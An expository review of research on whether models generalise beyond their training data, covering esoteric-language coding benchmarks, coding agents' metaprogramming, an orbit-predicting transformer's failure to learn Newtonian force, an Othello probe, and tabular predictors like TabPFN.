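*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses rarity as evidence that a task is unfamiliar. It asks for solutions to 80 short programming problems in five esoteric languages, which are designed to be odd or difficult. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. On the code-sharing site GitHub, about 685,000 repositories are tagged Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays.

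The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in the esoteric languages, even though every prompt included the language's documentation. Adding three solved examples in context raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in four of the languages. The models had tools to edit files and run programs any number of times, and they could submit up to three solutions per problem. The table compares the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

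| Language | Tagged repositories | One answer, no tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% with tools, while Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. The two strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, then ran that code and corrected the generator. When forbidden to do this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. JavaScript and Rust worked about as well as Python for GPT-5.4, so the benefit came from working in a familiar language.

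Even without a generator, running programs raised the success rate from 2.5% to 36% (29 of 80). The generator turned most of each unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. Weaker models could not apply this strategy from a description alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when it also received a library of Python helper functions.

These results show that a model that fails in a single answer may succeed when it can test its work, so the first experiment measured only how well the model does without that chance. The comparison with Python also doesn't separate how rare a language is from how difficult it is. Brainfuck is hard even for experienced programmers, and models might still score low on a common language with the same eight commands.

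### A model that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by training their own model. They simulated 10 million solar systems with different stars, planets and orbits, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict where each planet would be next. The model passed the usual test of predicting on new tasks, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems it had never seen.

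The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. In that theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that follows. A model that had learned it should use these quantities, known as the state, when it learns something new. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Create a small dataset of orbits whose labels depend only on the state.
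2. Fine-tune the model on it, which means continuing its training on the new data.
3. Record its predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with many datasets and check whether similar states receive similar predictions.

With 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the predictions had little relation to the state. They were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states.

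In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. When the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that was given the true state instead of the orbit.

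Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these tests do not measure in-context learning. In a smaller test that did, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the size of the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor.

The task is easy for anyone who recognises that the outcomes are gravitational forces. The masses are constant within one system, so the force is c/r² with one unknown constant c. In the published prompt, the outcome is 0.00002908 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), which gives c = 0.0212. A second labelled point gives the same value. The predicted force at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), is therefore 0.0000323. But nothing in the prompt identified the outcomes as forces. The models had surely been trained on text about Newton's law, so they may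 have failed because they didn't recognise the task, not because they couldn't apply the law. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025.

#### Objections

The main reply is that the problem lies in how the model received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, note that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Before training, the token vectors for neighbouring bins are no more closely related than those for distant bins. In the trained model, the best linear readout of these vectors explained only 86% of the variation in position. A model that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on its square.

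Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinates themselves and added noise to the context so that small errors would not build up. They varied the number of past positions each model could use, and tested which quantities they could read from its internal activity with a linear formula. The table shows the share of variation in each quantity that the formula explained.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
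|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton, while the model given two positions represents the force. The model with the longer context predicted more accurately, so choosing by lowest error would have favoured the model that represented the force less well.

The reply gives a plausible reason for the original failure, but it also supports the broader conclusion that accurate prediction does not determine which rule a model has learned. It solves an easier problem, because every orbit in its data has the same gravitational constant and central mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position. In the original data, the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times that of the Sun. Two positions give a planet's speed but not its star's mass, so a context of two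 positions could not have determined the force in that data. Being able to read the force from the model also does not show that the model would use it on a new task, which is what the probe of Vafa and colleagues tests.

It is also very hard to infer a planet's mass from its orbit, because light and heavy planets follow almost the same path around a star. The force is proportional to that mass, so the model could not have calculated the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces on each planet to remove the effect of its mass. For the simulated systems, they included two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the results were again poor.

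#### Legal moves in Othello

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. In the probe, models also tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. The training objective rewards knowing which moves can come next, and the models appear to have learned mainly what they needed to know about the board for that.

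The probe does not capture everything the model learned from training on games, so a model can score low on it and still transfer usefully to a new task. When fine-tuned to predict which player had more pieces, the transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Yet the two scored almost equally, at 0.70 and 0.71, on one of the probe's two measures, which is how consistently a model gives the same answer for the same board.

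### Predictors for tables

In-context predictors for tables are the practical models most similar to the regression transformers. The best known, TabPFN, is a transformer that receives a table of labelled rows, such as patients with known diagnoses, and predicts the label of a further row. Its designers trained it on artificial tables generated from randomly drawn cause-and-effect relationships between the columns, so they know the training distribution exactly, as in the regression experiments. Because every real table comes from a different source, predicting well on real tables means succeeding on shifted tasks.

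*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised models for tables, graphs, time series and other structured data. It treats TabPFN as a strong general-purpose competitor to language models. TabPFN's architecture isn't built for one particular kind of structure, and its inductive biases come mainly from the synthetic tasks it was trained on. With a few added features, it can also forecast time series. When its input columns summarise each node's neighbours in a network, it is competitive with well-tuned models designed for networks.

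This is encouraging evidence that a broad enough set of training tasks can prepare a model for data it has never seen, as the theory of Ma and colleagues suggests. But someone first has to convert the time series or network into a suitable table, and part of the success is due to that conversion, much as the coding agents succeeded by turning Brainfuck problems into Python problems. Even when we know the training distribution, we don't know how far a real table lies from it, because nobody knows the process that generated the table.

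Language models can read tables as text, but their scores are harder to interpret. Rezaee's review cites TabLLM, a language model for tables that comes close to decision-tree methods with very few labelled rows. It also cites evidence that memorised benchmarks could explain some strong results of this kind. If a public table was in the training text, a correct answer may be recall, in which case the test measures seen-task error. Training only on artificial tables rules out this kind of recall.

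#### The case against replacement

Rezaee finds no evidence that language models can replace specialised models in general. In one study behind this conclusion, researchers removed the language model from three widely cited systems for forecasting time series. The much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. In another, researchers asked the same model the same question about the same network and changed only how the text described the network. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

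The order of the input can cause a similar problem. Shuffling the rows of a table does not change the right answer or the least-squares fit, but it can change the output of the standard transformers behind language models, because they encode each token's position and let each token attend only to earlier ones. This can happen even when a model also generates a correct statement that the order is irrelevant.

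A language model can give the user a good prediction without doing the calculation itself, by writing a program that fits decision trees to the data. Rezaee calls this orchestration and does not count it as replacement, because a specialised method still does the statistical work. The distinction matters little to a user who only needs the prediction, but it matters for in-context learning, because the model's success then depends on recognising which program to write, while the program infers the rule from the data.

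The review also does not prove that replacement is impossible. Direct tests exist for only some kinds of data, and Rezaee proposes an experiment to measure the remaining difference. A single author selected the papers. When a second rater applied the same selection rule, the two agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### What carries over from regression

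The clearest parallel is that accurate predictions don't always show which underlying rule a model has learned, as with the orbit model. Common tasks also seem to affect uncommon ones in language models, since the models need more examples to follow reversed labels than to change persona. That evidence is weaker because nobody has measured how common either task was in the training text.

The numerical thresholds from the regression experiments can't be applied directly to language models, because there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a language model's training text or to assign a dimension to a task like sentiment classification. The regression transformers also answered in a single pass, whereas a coding agent can run a program and try again if it fails. A gap in the model's first answers may therefore not appear in the agent's final answers.

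None of these tests of language models measures the task gap, which would require comparing a model's error on seen tasks with its error on equally difficult new ones. They also test only finished models, so they cannot show whether language models learn a general rule and later replace it with memorisation, as some small transformers do. A developer who controls the training text could investigate both questions by choosing two equally difficult artificial tasks, including only one in the text, and measuring the model's accuracy on each throughout training.
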